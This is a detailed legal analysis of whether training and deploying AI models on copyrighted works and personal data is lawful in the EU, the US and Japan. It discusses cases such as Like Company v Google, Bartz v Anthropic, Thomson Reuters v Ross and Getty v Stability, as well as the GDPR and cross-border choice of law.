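The judgment is not final; an appeal was pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in September 2026. The first court saw no need to refer the case to the Court of Justice, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025), but the appeal court could still do so. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz, on his blog TechnoLlama, found parts of the reasoning helpful and others unconvincing.

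### Like Company v Google

The case that has reached the Court of Justice is mostly about chatbot answers. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs a free, ad-funded news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and critics who feared for the dolphins, neither of which was in the article.

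Like Company sued in Budapest under the press publishers' right, which Article 15 of the 2019 directive created. This right lets publishers control how internet services use their publications online. It is separate from the copyright in the articles, which Like Company does not claim. The Budapest court asked the Court of Justice two questions about whether training infringes the press publishers' right or falls under the mining exception, and two about Gemini's answers.

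Szpunar considers both training questions hypothetical and advises the Court not to answer them. There is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of a press publication anyway. He still discusses training for completeness, but warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that he will sometimes give only "a provisional view" on the hypothetical matters and may refine it in later cases.

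His provisional view is that training involves copying protected works, but that the mining exception in Article 4 generally permits it. Developers must still respect opt-outs and have lawful access to the works, so they may not get around technical protections or collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. He suggests that publishers use the public summary of training data that the AI Act requires to check whether a developer respected their opt-out.

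Szpunar is more sympathetic to publishers on retrieval. He thinks that using a fetched article to answer a question is an online use and can infringe the publishers' right in two ways:

- The chatbot reaches the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or an effective technical barrier against scraping.
- The answer reuses the article's wording or way of telling the story so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

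The law protects a publisher's investment in its articles without giving it a monopoly on the news, so a chatbot may report facts from them, such as that Kozsó wants dolphins in the lake. Szpunar also thinks a chatbot's provider infringes the separate right to make articles available to the public if the chatbot's answers systematically contain the articles' recognisable expression. The provider is responsible if such uses are part of its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps against them, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

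A training opt-out may not help a publisher much. The first kind of infringement depends on an effective technical barrier, and robots.txt alone would probably not qualify because it does not stop anyone. But Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to let chatbots reuse them, so these publishers can still sue over an answer that copies too closely.

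Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents Szpunar's opinion as a loss for Google. Rijo's account is more balanced, because Szpunar also accepts training in general and doubts that the dolphin summary infringes anything. Schrepel's *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026) criticises the opinion for assuming that publishers have the power to bargain.

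The opinion does not bind the Court, although the judges often follow such advice. If they accept Szpunar's advice not to answer the training questions, the Court will not rule on his view of Article 4. National courts would probably still cite his view. If the judges do interpret Article 4, courts across the EU will have to follow their interpretation, including the Munich court that hears OpenAI's appeal.

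### Was the exception meant for generative AI?

Many authors and some scholars argue that the EU's exception for text and data mining was not meant to cover the training of generative AI. The preamble to the directive, which lawmakers adopted in April 2019, presents mining as a way of "gaining new knowledge and discovering new trends". A typical use would be searching thousands of medical papers for a link between a drug and a side effect, which produces nothing that competes with the papers. A language model, however, can write articles, songs and stories that compete with the works it learned from.

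This difference matters because of the three-step test, which limits all copyright exceptions in EU law. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder's interests. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a scholarly analysis of the Like Company case, argues that training may involve copying and that outputs matter under this test when they substitute for the originals. The European Copyright Society, a group of independent scholars, urged the Court to be cautious in the case.

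Szpunar reaches the opposite conclusion from the exception's wording, context and purpose, and finds that training passes the three-step test. The wording supports him, because the directive covers "any" automated analytical technique and its list of results is open-ended. Its preamble also mentions businesses that use mining to develop new applications and technologies, so lawmakers knew that Article 4 would serve commercial developers. They included the opt-out for rights holders who did not want to take part.

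The AI Act gives developers their best argument that Article 4 of the Copyright Directive covers AI training. Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires them to honour Article 4 opt-outs when they build general-purpose models, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training those models. The Hamburg Regional Court made the same point in the LAION case. Biga adds that authors can still enforce their copyright against infringing outputs even if training is free.

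Together these arguments make it likely that Article 4 covers ordinary training. They are weaker evidence of what lawmakers intended in 2019, since the AI Act came five years later, and they do not resolve the Munich court's objection about memorisation. A model that has learned how German pop songs rhyme has plausibly extracted information from them, but it is much harder to call it data analysis when a model memorises a song and can reproduce it.

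## When does US law require permission to train?

In the United States, a developer needs permission to copy a work for training unless the copying is fair use. Judges decide that case by case, after someone sues. Congress has not passed an exception for text and data mining like those in Japan and the EU, or an opt-out that developers must honour. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled that training a legal search engine on a competitor's editorial notes was not fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) describes the law as still unsettled in early November. No appeals court appears to have ruled on training a generative model.

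### The four factors

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors, which judges weigh together:

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A use is transformative if it serves a different purpose from the original. Developers argue that people read a novel for its story, while a model analyses it for patterns in language. Authors reply that the model learns those patterns so that it can write stories.
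- The nature of the work. Copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones, so this factor helps a novelist more than a newspaper.
- The amount used. Training usually copies whole works, which normally counts against the copier. But courts have accepted complete copies where the purpose required them, as when Google scanned millions of books to make them searchable.
- The effect on the work's potential market or value. A model could do harm by reproducing the work, by costing the owner licence fees, or by filling the market with new works that compete with it. This last kind of harm is called market dilution.

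The table shows which side each factor favoured in the three main rulings on training.

| Ruling | What the developer trained | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount | Market effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (2025) | Language models, on books | Anthropic | Authors | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Kadrey v. Meta (2025) | Language models, on books | Meta | Authors | Meta | Meta |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (2026) | A legal search engine, on editorial notes | Thomson Reuters | Ross, slightly | Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters |

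The side that won on the purpose of the use also won on market effect. The two factors are connected because courts are less willing to count lost licence fees as harm when the use is transformative.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over a central library of books it had built. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw them away. It then picked books from the library for training.

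Judge William Alsup assessed each kind of copying separately in his ruling of June 23, 2025. He found that the training was highly transformative and therefore fair use, noting that the authors did not claim Claude gave users copies of their books. Scanning the printed books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for. But keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called this split "somewhat nuanced".

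Alsup rejected the authors' argument that Claude would flood the market with competing books. He replied that teaching schoolchildren to write also produces competing authors, and that copyright does not protect anyone from that kind of competition. He also held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to the market for licensing books as training data.

Under this reasoning, a developer can buy a used copy of a novel, scan it and train on it without the author's permission. The author earns nothing from the sale.

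### The $1.5 billion settlement

The authors could still seek damages for the pirated library, and Alsup let them sue on behalf of other copyright owners. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement. For the roughly 482,000 books covered by the settlement, damages could have totalled between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

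The settlement covers far fewer than seven million books because many of the downloads were duplicates and because owners qualified only if they had registered their copyright in the US in time. Most web pages would not qualify, since few people register a blog post or a forum comment.

Under the settlement, Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, but not its models. The settlement covers only past conduct and does not license future training. Copyright owners can still sue over what Claude outputs. Mills reports that other plaintiffs already cite the payment per book as a benchmark for damages. That payment is a poor guide to the value of a training licence because it reflects the risk of a huge award for piracy. Developers can also face claims over how they got the material. For example, Canadian news publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2026 accuse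 it of getting around technical protections.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a case brought by thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had also downloaded their books from pirate libraries and used them to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, but he considered market harm the most important factor and criticised Alsup for dismissing it.

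The authors' two main arguments about harm failed. They claimed that Llama could reproduce their books, but even tests designed to extract the text got no more than about fifty words from any book. They also claimed lost licence fees, which Chhabria rejected as circular. Anyone who relies on fair use could have paid for a licence instead, so if the missing fee always counted as harm, the market-harm factor would always favour the copyright owner.

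Chhabria thought market dilution was a much better argument. A model trained on romance novels could help people produce huge numbers of new ones, and readers who buy those may buy fewer of the originals. This could happen even if no new novel copied a sentence from an old one. He expected the effect to be strongest for ordinary genre fiction and weaker for famous authors, whose readers want their books in particular. He also worried that unknown authors might never find readers in such a crowded market.

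Meta won because the authors had barely mentioned dilution and offered no evidence of it. Chhabria stressed that he had not found Meta's training lawful in general, and his ruling binds only the thirteen authors. Helena Ward likewise concludes in EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) that both California rulings leave later cases to be decided on their own facts.

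The judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup considered the pirated library a separate use that needed its own justification, while Chhabria considered the downloads part of the training they were meant for. If other courts follow Chhabria, a developer that trains on pirated books could avoid the kind of liability that led Anthropic to settle.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that lawyers use to search court opinions. The opinions are public, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which summarize the points of law in each opinion and link to the relevant passages. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a competing search engine that let lawyers ask questions in plain language and returned passages from about ten million opinions.

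To train the engine to identify good answers, Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. For example, a headnote stating that a landlord must give notice before entering could become the question "Must a landlord give notice before entering?" The "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Ross benefited from the Westlaw editors' choice of passages as well as their wording.

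Ross's own expert found 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. Judge Stephanos Bibas compared the texts and concluded that Ross had clearly copied 2,243 of them. He had planned to leave fair use to a jury but instead ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025).

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his ruling on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves first found the headnotes original enough for copyright. *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that the editors had to choose which legal issue to cover, which facts to include and how to phrase them. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that supports wide access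 to authors' work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

Ross argued that its use was fair because it had used the headnotes only to train its engine and never showed them to customers. The court called this "arguably" a slight difference but focused on the training's purpose. Westlaw uses headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same. The court therefore called the use "minimally transformative, at best".

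Ross compared its copying to Google's book scanning and to earlier cases about software, in which courts had allowed copying that no customer would see. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why the court rejected both comparisons. Google's search tool served a different purpose from the books and could lead people to buy them, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. In the software cases, programmers had to copy code to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. The court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," and Ross could have written its questions from the public opinions but used headnotes because they were quicker.

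The headnotes were published and mostly factual, which helped Ross slightly. Ross also pointed out that it had copied a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. But the court considered each headnote a complete work and found that Ross had taken more than it needed.

The court decided the market factor in Thomson Reuters's favour mainly because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The court also described how Ross's staff tried to get into Westlaw under false pretences, which it thought counted against Ross if good faith still matters in fair use.

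The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". It pointed out that Ross's engine was not generative, because it only returned existing passages. A language model can produce text for thousands of purposes unrelated to any one source, so its developer has a better argument that training is transformative. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, still argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) that the court's reasoning threatens these developers too. His view seems most plausible for a specialised product, such as a model trained on medical textbooks and sold to medical students as a replacement for the books.

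### Does a licensing market rule out fair use?

Montgomery-Reeves begins her opinion in the Ross decision with two reasons why the training was not fair use. Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw, and it used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Neither reason depends on a licensing market, so Mills overstates the decision by writing that, under it, training is not fair use if a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging.

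The court did consider licensing as part of the market factor. In a passage that Mills quotes, it described the market for headnote licences for AI training as "rapidly developing". It noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on headnotes, and did not think the lack of licences to other companies proved there was no market. According to Barry Sookman (2025), who quotes the earlier ruling, Bibas had also considered data for training legal AI an "obvious" potential market.

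According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Thomson Reuters argued at the appeal hearing in June 2026 that Ross had paid another company after failing to get a licence, which showed that training data had a buyer. Ross replied that nobody else had used headnotes for AI, so there was no market to harm.

Later in the same article, Mills describes a narrower rule, that an emerging market can be enough for the market factor to weigh against a developer. That fits the decision better, but market effect is only one of four fair use factors, and Ross also lost on the factor that covers the purpose of the use. A court that finds a use highly transformative could give the same licensing market little or no weight, as Alsup did.

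The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Judges in California and New York, where authors and publishers have brought many of the main cases against AI companies, can follow it or not. Copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs elsewhere to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

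### Should lost fees and dilution count?

Owners' best argument about licence fees is that a market already exists, since some AI companies pay for training data. They can also cite a 1994 ruling by a federal appeals court in New York against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. Publishers already had a system for licensing photocopies, so the court counted the lost fees as harm. It limited such claims to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", which avoids some of the circularity that troubled Chhabria.

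Developers answer that owners cannot claim a market for transformative uses, however many licences they sell. The same New York court took this view in 2006, when a publisher reproduced concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, applies this argument to AI in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), submitted in the OpenAI litigation. He adds that companies sometimes buy licences to get access to material or avoid a lawsuit, so these deals do not prove that a wider market exists. He also thinks licensing content at internet scale is impossible. This point is convincing for billions of web pages by unknown authors, but much less so for a few large publishers that already sell licences.

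Owners who argue dilution can rely on the wording of the Copyright Act, which refers to the effect on a work's potential market or value and doesn't require a competing product to copy the work. A model can write a passable thriller in minutes, partly because its developer copied thousands of thrillers. Human competitors can't write on that scale, which is why Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren.

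The best reply is that copyright protects an author's expression, not the author's income. Anyone may write another thriller in the same style, so it would be odd if harm from that lawful competition made the earlier copying unlawful. Sag also argues that individual rights are a poor fit for such a collective harm. A model trained on a million books would flood the market just as much without any one of them, so a single author would struggle to show that copying their book made a difference. Sag accepts, though, that indirect substitution for an author's expression could count in some cases.

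The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, sided largely with copyright owners in a May 2025 report that does not bind courts. It concluded that training is more likely to be fair use when it serves research or analysis that does not produce competing works. It found that commercial training on vast numbers of works to make content that competes with them goes beyond the established limits of fair use, especially if the developer got the works illegally. The Office accepted dilution as a form of market harm, while acknowledging that courts had little precedent for it. It also thought that lost licensing fees should count as harm where licensing is available or likely to become feasible.

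The dilution theory rests on a reasonable reading of the Copyright Act, but owners would still need evidence that AI-written works reduced their sales and that training on protected works caused the drop. Thomson Reuters could prove harm much more easily, because customers had left Westlaw for Ross.

### The OpenAI litigation in New York

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan may be the next to rule on both questions. He is hearing about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those that the Authors Guild and The New York Times filed in 2023. In September 2026, the parties asked him to decide without a trial whether training was fair use (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works without reproducing them. Publishers call the training unlicensed copying for products that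 compete with their own. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that in October the news organisations urged Stein not to let companies freely copy entire articles. Stein does not appear to have ruled by early December.

More money is at stake than in the Anthropic case. The publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If each work qualified for the minimum award of $750, damages would total about $8.1 billion.

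On November 6, Stein accepted 56 briefs from people and organisations outside the case. Publishers', musicians' and actors' groups support the plaintiffs, as does the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several technology groups support OpenAI and Microsoft. Not all creators side with the plaintiffs. Authors Alliance backs the AI companies. A brief joined by the actor Cate Blanchett officially takes no side, but its argument that training licences are workable helps the publishers.

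The US government also backs OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*, it told Stein that training generative tools on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability for infringement. This is hard to reconcile with the Copyright Office's report from the previous year. Stein does not have to follow either, but he is bound by earlier decisions of the federal appeals court in New York, including the Google Books ruling, which favours OpenAI, and the Texaco ruling, which helps the publishers.

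The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. It thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The EU's Advocate General similarly distinguished training from retrieval in the Google case. If Stein made the same distinction, The New York Times could lose its claim over the articles OpenAI trained on and still win damages for ChatGPT's answers.

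### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace this case-by-case approach with a rule. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without express prior consent. Silence would count as refusal, the opposite of Japan's rule. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch introduced the same month, would not change fair use but would let copyright owners subpoena developers to find out whether their works were used in training. Neither bill appears to have passed, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

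## How would one training set fare in Japan, the EU and the US?

A developer could use most of the same training set freely in Japan, would need licences for much of it in the EU, and would have to wait for the courts in the US. Suppose a company wants to build and sell a general-purpose language model. Its engineers have copied six sources, and they do not want the model to reproduce any particular work:

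- Articles from a newspaper that anyone can read for free. Its robots.txt file closes the site to AI training crawlers, and it does not sell its archive as data.
- Posts from an open forum. Its terms of use forbid scraping in ordinary English, but its robots.txt file has no matching rule.
- Books from a pirate site.
- A database that its owner sells to companies for analysis. The developer has not paid for it.
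- Books whose copyright has expired.
- Personal blogs with no opt-out, in which people write about their health, families and neighbours.

The table assumes that all copying and training happen in one place. "Settled" means the answer follows from a statute or official guidance and few lawyers dispute it. "Contested" means courts or public authorities have taken opposing views. "Open" means they have hardly addressed the question.

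| Source | Japan | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper that opted out | No licence needed (settled) | Licence needed (settled) | Depends on fair use (contested) |
| Forum that forbids scraping | No copyright licence needed, but the forum may have a contract claim (open) | Licence needed if ordinary-language terms count as an opt-out (contested) | Depends on fair use; the forum may also have a contract claim (contested) |
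| Pirated books | Probably no licence needed (open) | Licence needed (settled) | Training may be fair use even if keeping the pirated copies is not (contested) |
| Database sold for analysis | Licence needed (settled) | Licence needed (settled) | Licence probably needed if the model competes with the database; otherwise unclear (contested) |
| Public-domain books | No licence needed (settled) | No licence needed (settled) | No licence needed (settled) |
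| Blogs with personal details | No copyright licence needed, but privacy law restricts some sensitive details (open) | Probably no copyright licence needed, but privacy law requires a legal basis (contested) | Depends on fair use; privacy law rarely covers public posts (contested) |

Only the public-domain books are safe to use in all three places, and even they need checking, because copyright terms differ. Hermann Hesse published *Narcissus and Goldmund* in 1930 and died in 1962. The German text has been free to use in Japan since 2013, because the term there was then fifty years from the author's death. It has been free in the US since January 2026, because its term there was 95 years from publication. In the EU, its copyright runs until the end of 2032.

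The regimes differ most on the pirated books. Japan's exception may cover them even though the developer got its copies unlawfully, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), while the EU's requires lawful access. The two California judges who ruled in 2025 split on whether downloading pirated copies was a separate wrong or part of the training.

In the EU, the developer needs a licence to train on the newspaper's articles, even though European judges still disagree about how far the mining exception covers training. If the exception applies, the newspaper's robots.txt file opts its articles out, and if it doesn't, the developer needs a licence anyway. The dispute matters much more for the blogs, whose owners have not said whether they allow training. If training were ruled to fall outside the exception, developers would need a licence for every website in the EU whose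 owner has said nothing.

Courts in EU countries already disagree about opt-outs written in ordinary language. The mining exception gives the right to opt out to rights holders, and forum posts usually belong to the people who wrote them, so a developer could also argue that the forum had no rights to reserve.

Contract claims in the US face a similar objection. In 2024, Judge Alsup, who later heard the Anthropic case, dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a scraping company, partly because X was trying to control posts that belonged to its users. Reddit is trying similar claims in a suit it filed against Anthropic in June 2025, which relies on contract and other state-law claims instead of copyright. In Japan, a website's terms could matter even without a contract. Chambers notes that if an AI agent recognises a ban on scraping and ignores it, a court may consider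 that when deciding whether the copying unreasonably harmed the copyright owner.

The database is the only source for which Japan is as strict as the EU. Japanese copyright protects a database only if it was compiled creatively, and Japan has no equivalent of the EU's separate right for databases that took substantial investment to build. But the owner of an uncreative database may have a claim under Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which protects data that a business regularly supplies to specific customers, has accumulated in large quantities and controls electronically.

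US copyright does not protect a collection of bare facts, so the seller of such a database would have to rely mainly on contract. If the database contains original writing, the Ross decision helps the seller against a competing product, but it is unclear whether the decision extends to a general chatbot.

Without licences, the company would have to drop one source in Japan and at least three in the EU. In the US it might be able to keep all six, or it might owe heavy damages.

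### Personal data

A blog may describe people who did not write it, such as a sister with cancer or a neighbour in debt. They own no copyright in the text, so the blogger can grant a copyright licence without their agreement. Privacy law concerns the person the data describes, and consent here means that this person agrees to the use.

#### The EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data, even if the data is public. Consent is one of six such bases, but no developer can get it from millions of strangers. Developers therefore usually rely on "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use data without consent if it has a good enough reason and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that reason.

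Ireland's privacy regulator, which supervises many large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national privacy regulators, when this basis covers AI. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) accepted that it can cover training, but only if the developer passes three tests:

1. The developer has a lawful, specific and real interest, such as building a chatbot.
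2. It needs the personal data for that purpose and has no less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data do not override the developer's.

Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that the degree of intrusion may depend on whether the developer has a direct relationship with the people whose data it uses. Their reasonable expectations also matter, as do safeguards such as replacing names with codes or offering an unconditional opt-out from the outset. For scraped data, the EDPB suggests that developers limit what they collect, including by leaving out sites that object through robots.txt. A blogger's robots.txt rule can therefore matter under privacy law as well as copyright law.

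The EDPB also said that a trained model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to delete the dataset or, in some cases, the model.

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the three tests on May 23, 2025, when a German consumer organisation tried to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused an injunction because it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It also gave weight to Meta's safeguards. The company used only adults' public posts, removed details such as names and email addresses, told users in advance and let them object.

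The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. It bans companies from using such data on the basis of legitimate interests alone, but makes an exception for facts that people have clearly made public about themselves. If a blogger writes about her own cancer and her sister's, the exception covers only her own. The Cologne court avoided this problem by holding that, where a company is not looking for sensitive data, the ban protects a third person only once that person asks for removal. This is convenient for developers, but the sister has to know that her illness is in a training set before she can ask.

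The ruling came from urgent proceedings, so it is only preliminary. It is also a weaker precedent for blogs than for Facebook, because Meta could notify its users and give them a form to fill in, whereas a blogger may never have heard of the company that scraped her site.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed stating in the GDPR itself that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object. It also proposed an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite a developer's efforts to keep it out. Both proposals came in the same package as the AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026, but the GDPR changes do not appear to have become law by early December.

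#### Japan

Under Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information, a business that has specified and published its purpose can collect ordinary personal data, such as names and everyday details from a blog, without consent or any other legal basis. But it normally needs consent to collect sensitive information, such as a medical history or criminal record, unless the person concerned or certain bodies, such as the press, made it public. In June 2023, Japan's privacy regulator warned OpenAI not to collect such information without consent and told it to remove any it found before training on the data.

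The 2026 amendment is meant to loosen this rule. It lets businesses collect sensitive information that is already public without consent if they use it only to produce statistics or for similar purposes, which can include AI development. They can also share personal data for those purposes without consent, subject to conditions such as publishing what they are doing. In return, the amendment introduces financial penalties for serious violations of the act.

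Much will depend on which models count as statistical. A model that has learned how patients describe chemotherapy fits that category fairly well. The comparison with statistics no longer holds if a stranger can also use the model to find out that a particular woman had chemotherapy.

#### The United States

The US has no general federal privacy law. Many states have their own, but these mostly exclude publicly available information. A Californian who posts her medical history on an open blog therefore cannot use the state's privacy act to keep it out of a training set.

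Narrower laws fill some of the gaps. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face, which matters if the blogs include photographs and the developer extracts facial measurements from them. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition service from scraped photographs, settled claims under that law and others by promising the people affected a 23% stake in the company. Federal rules require a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces those rules, considers separate consent necessary for passing the data on for AI training.

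The same blog post about a sister's cancer could therefore lead to a deletion order in the EU, fall under a statistics exception in Japan and raise no privacy issue in most of the US.

### Whose law applies when training crosses borders?

Suppose the company now copies all six sources and trains its model in Japan, then sells access to the model in Europe. A French newspaper that has opted out wants to sue.

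Copyright is territorial, so each country's law covers what happens there. The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which country's law governs claims outside contract. In *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, Poesen (2025) explains that under Article 8(1) of the regulation, the law of the country where training took place applies. Even a European court would therefore apply Japanese law to the copying in Japan. Moving to Japan would not help the newspaper either, because Chambers notes that Japan gives foreign copyright owners the same protection as Japanese ones, so Article 30-4 applies equally to French articles.

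Japan's choice-of-law rules leave a little more room for argument. A request for an injunction normally falls under the law of the place where someone used the work, but a claim for damages falls under the law of the place where the result occurred. Chambers warns that both places are hard to identify when the servers, developers and users are in different countries.

#### The AI Act's recital 106

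The EU tried to close this gap through the AI Act. Recital 106, part of the Act's preamble, says that any company selling a general-purpose model in the EU should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. The EU wanted to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training under weaker rules.

MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports that João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. The binding text, Article 53(1)(c), only requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If that law does not cover copying in Japan, a developer can argue that its policy does not have to cover it either.

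The best answer to this argument is that the AI Act regulates access to the EU market. The European Copyright Society (2025) contrasts the copyright directive, which protects private rights within a territory, with the AI Act, a public law that sets conditions for importing and using AI products. The EU can require an imported toy to meet its safety standards without claiming to govern the factory, and it could treat respect for opt-outs the same way. The comparison is imperfect, though, because copyright opt-outs have little to do with how safely a model works.

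If the broad reading is right, the company could break the AI Act without infringing anyone's copyright. The Commission could fine it, but the French newspaper would still have no claim for the copying in Japan. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have less reason to test the narrow reading, because they have promised to obey robots.txt.

#### The Advocate General and training abroad

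The Google case before the Court of Justice may not settle whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. Szpunar discusses this, but only as one of the hypothetical matters that he advises the Court to leave aside. He does, however, consider it consistent with territoriality to apply the press publishers' right to chatbot answers.

At the hearing in March 2026, Szpunar raised the comparison of a book copied in one country and distributed in another. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* calls his line of questioning "particularly problematic". Selling imported pirate copies can infringe copyright because each book contains the author's text. The comparison works for a model only if it also contains the works it learned from.

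#### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI in the High Court in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty originally accused Stability of copying its photographs in the UK to train the model, but dropped this claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had taken place there.

Getty kept a claim about the finished model. UK law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work, which can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because British users could download it.

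Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on November 4, 2025. She accepted that an article could be intangible, so software was not automatically exempt. But she found that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about early versions of the model, which sometimes put Getty's watermarks on generated images. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

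One week after her judgment, the Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics. The two courts applied different laws to different evidence, but the Munich court was also much readier to treat information spread across a model's weights as a copy.

Under the London ruling, a company can train a model abroad and bring it into the UK without infringing copyright, as long as the model does not contain the works it was trained on. The Munich ruling means that a company can infringe copyright by storing a model in Germany if the model has memorised a work, even if the company trained it in Japan. Under either ruling, training abroad does not protect a company from claims over what its model outputs in Europe.

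Privacy law reaches further across borders than copyright does. The GDPR can apply to a company outside the EU if it offers services to people there or monitors their behaviour. So if the company trains its chatbot in Japan on French blogs and sells it in France, the GDPR may still apply.

### Do developers move training to permissive countries?

There is little public evidence that developers move training to countries with more permissive rules. Japan's exception has covered commercial training since January 2019, yet no major foreign developer appears to have moved its main training there because of it. OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo in 2024, but that shows interest in Japanese customers and engineers, not where it trains its models.

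Most large training runs seem to happen where the computers are. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the US had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. Chips, electricity and investment can explain that pattern without reference to copyright. If developers chose locations mainly for their copyright law, they would have good reason to prefer Japan to the US, where they face potential damages in the billions.

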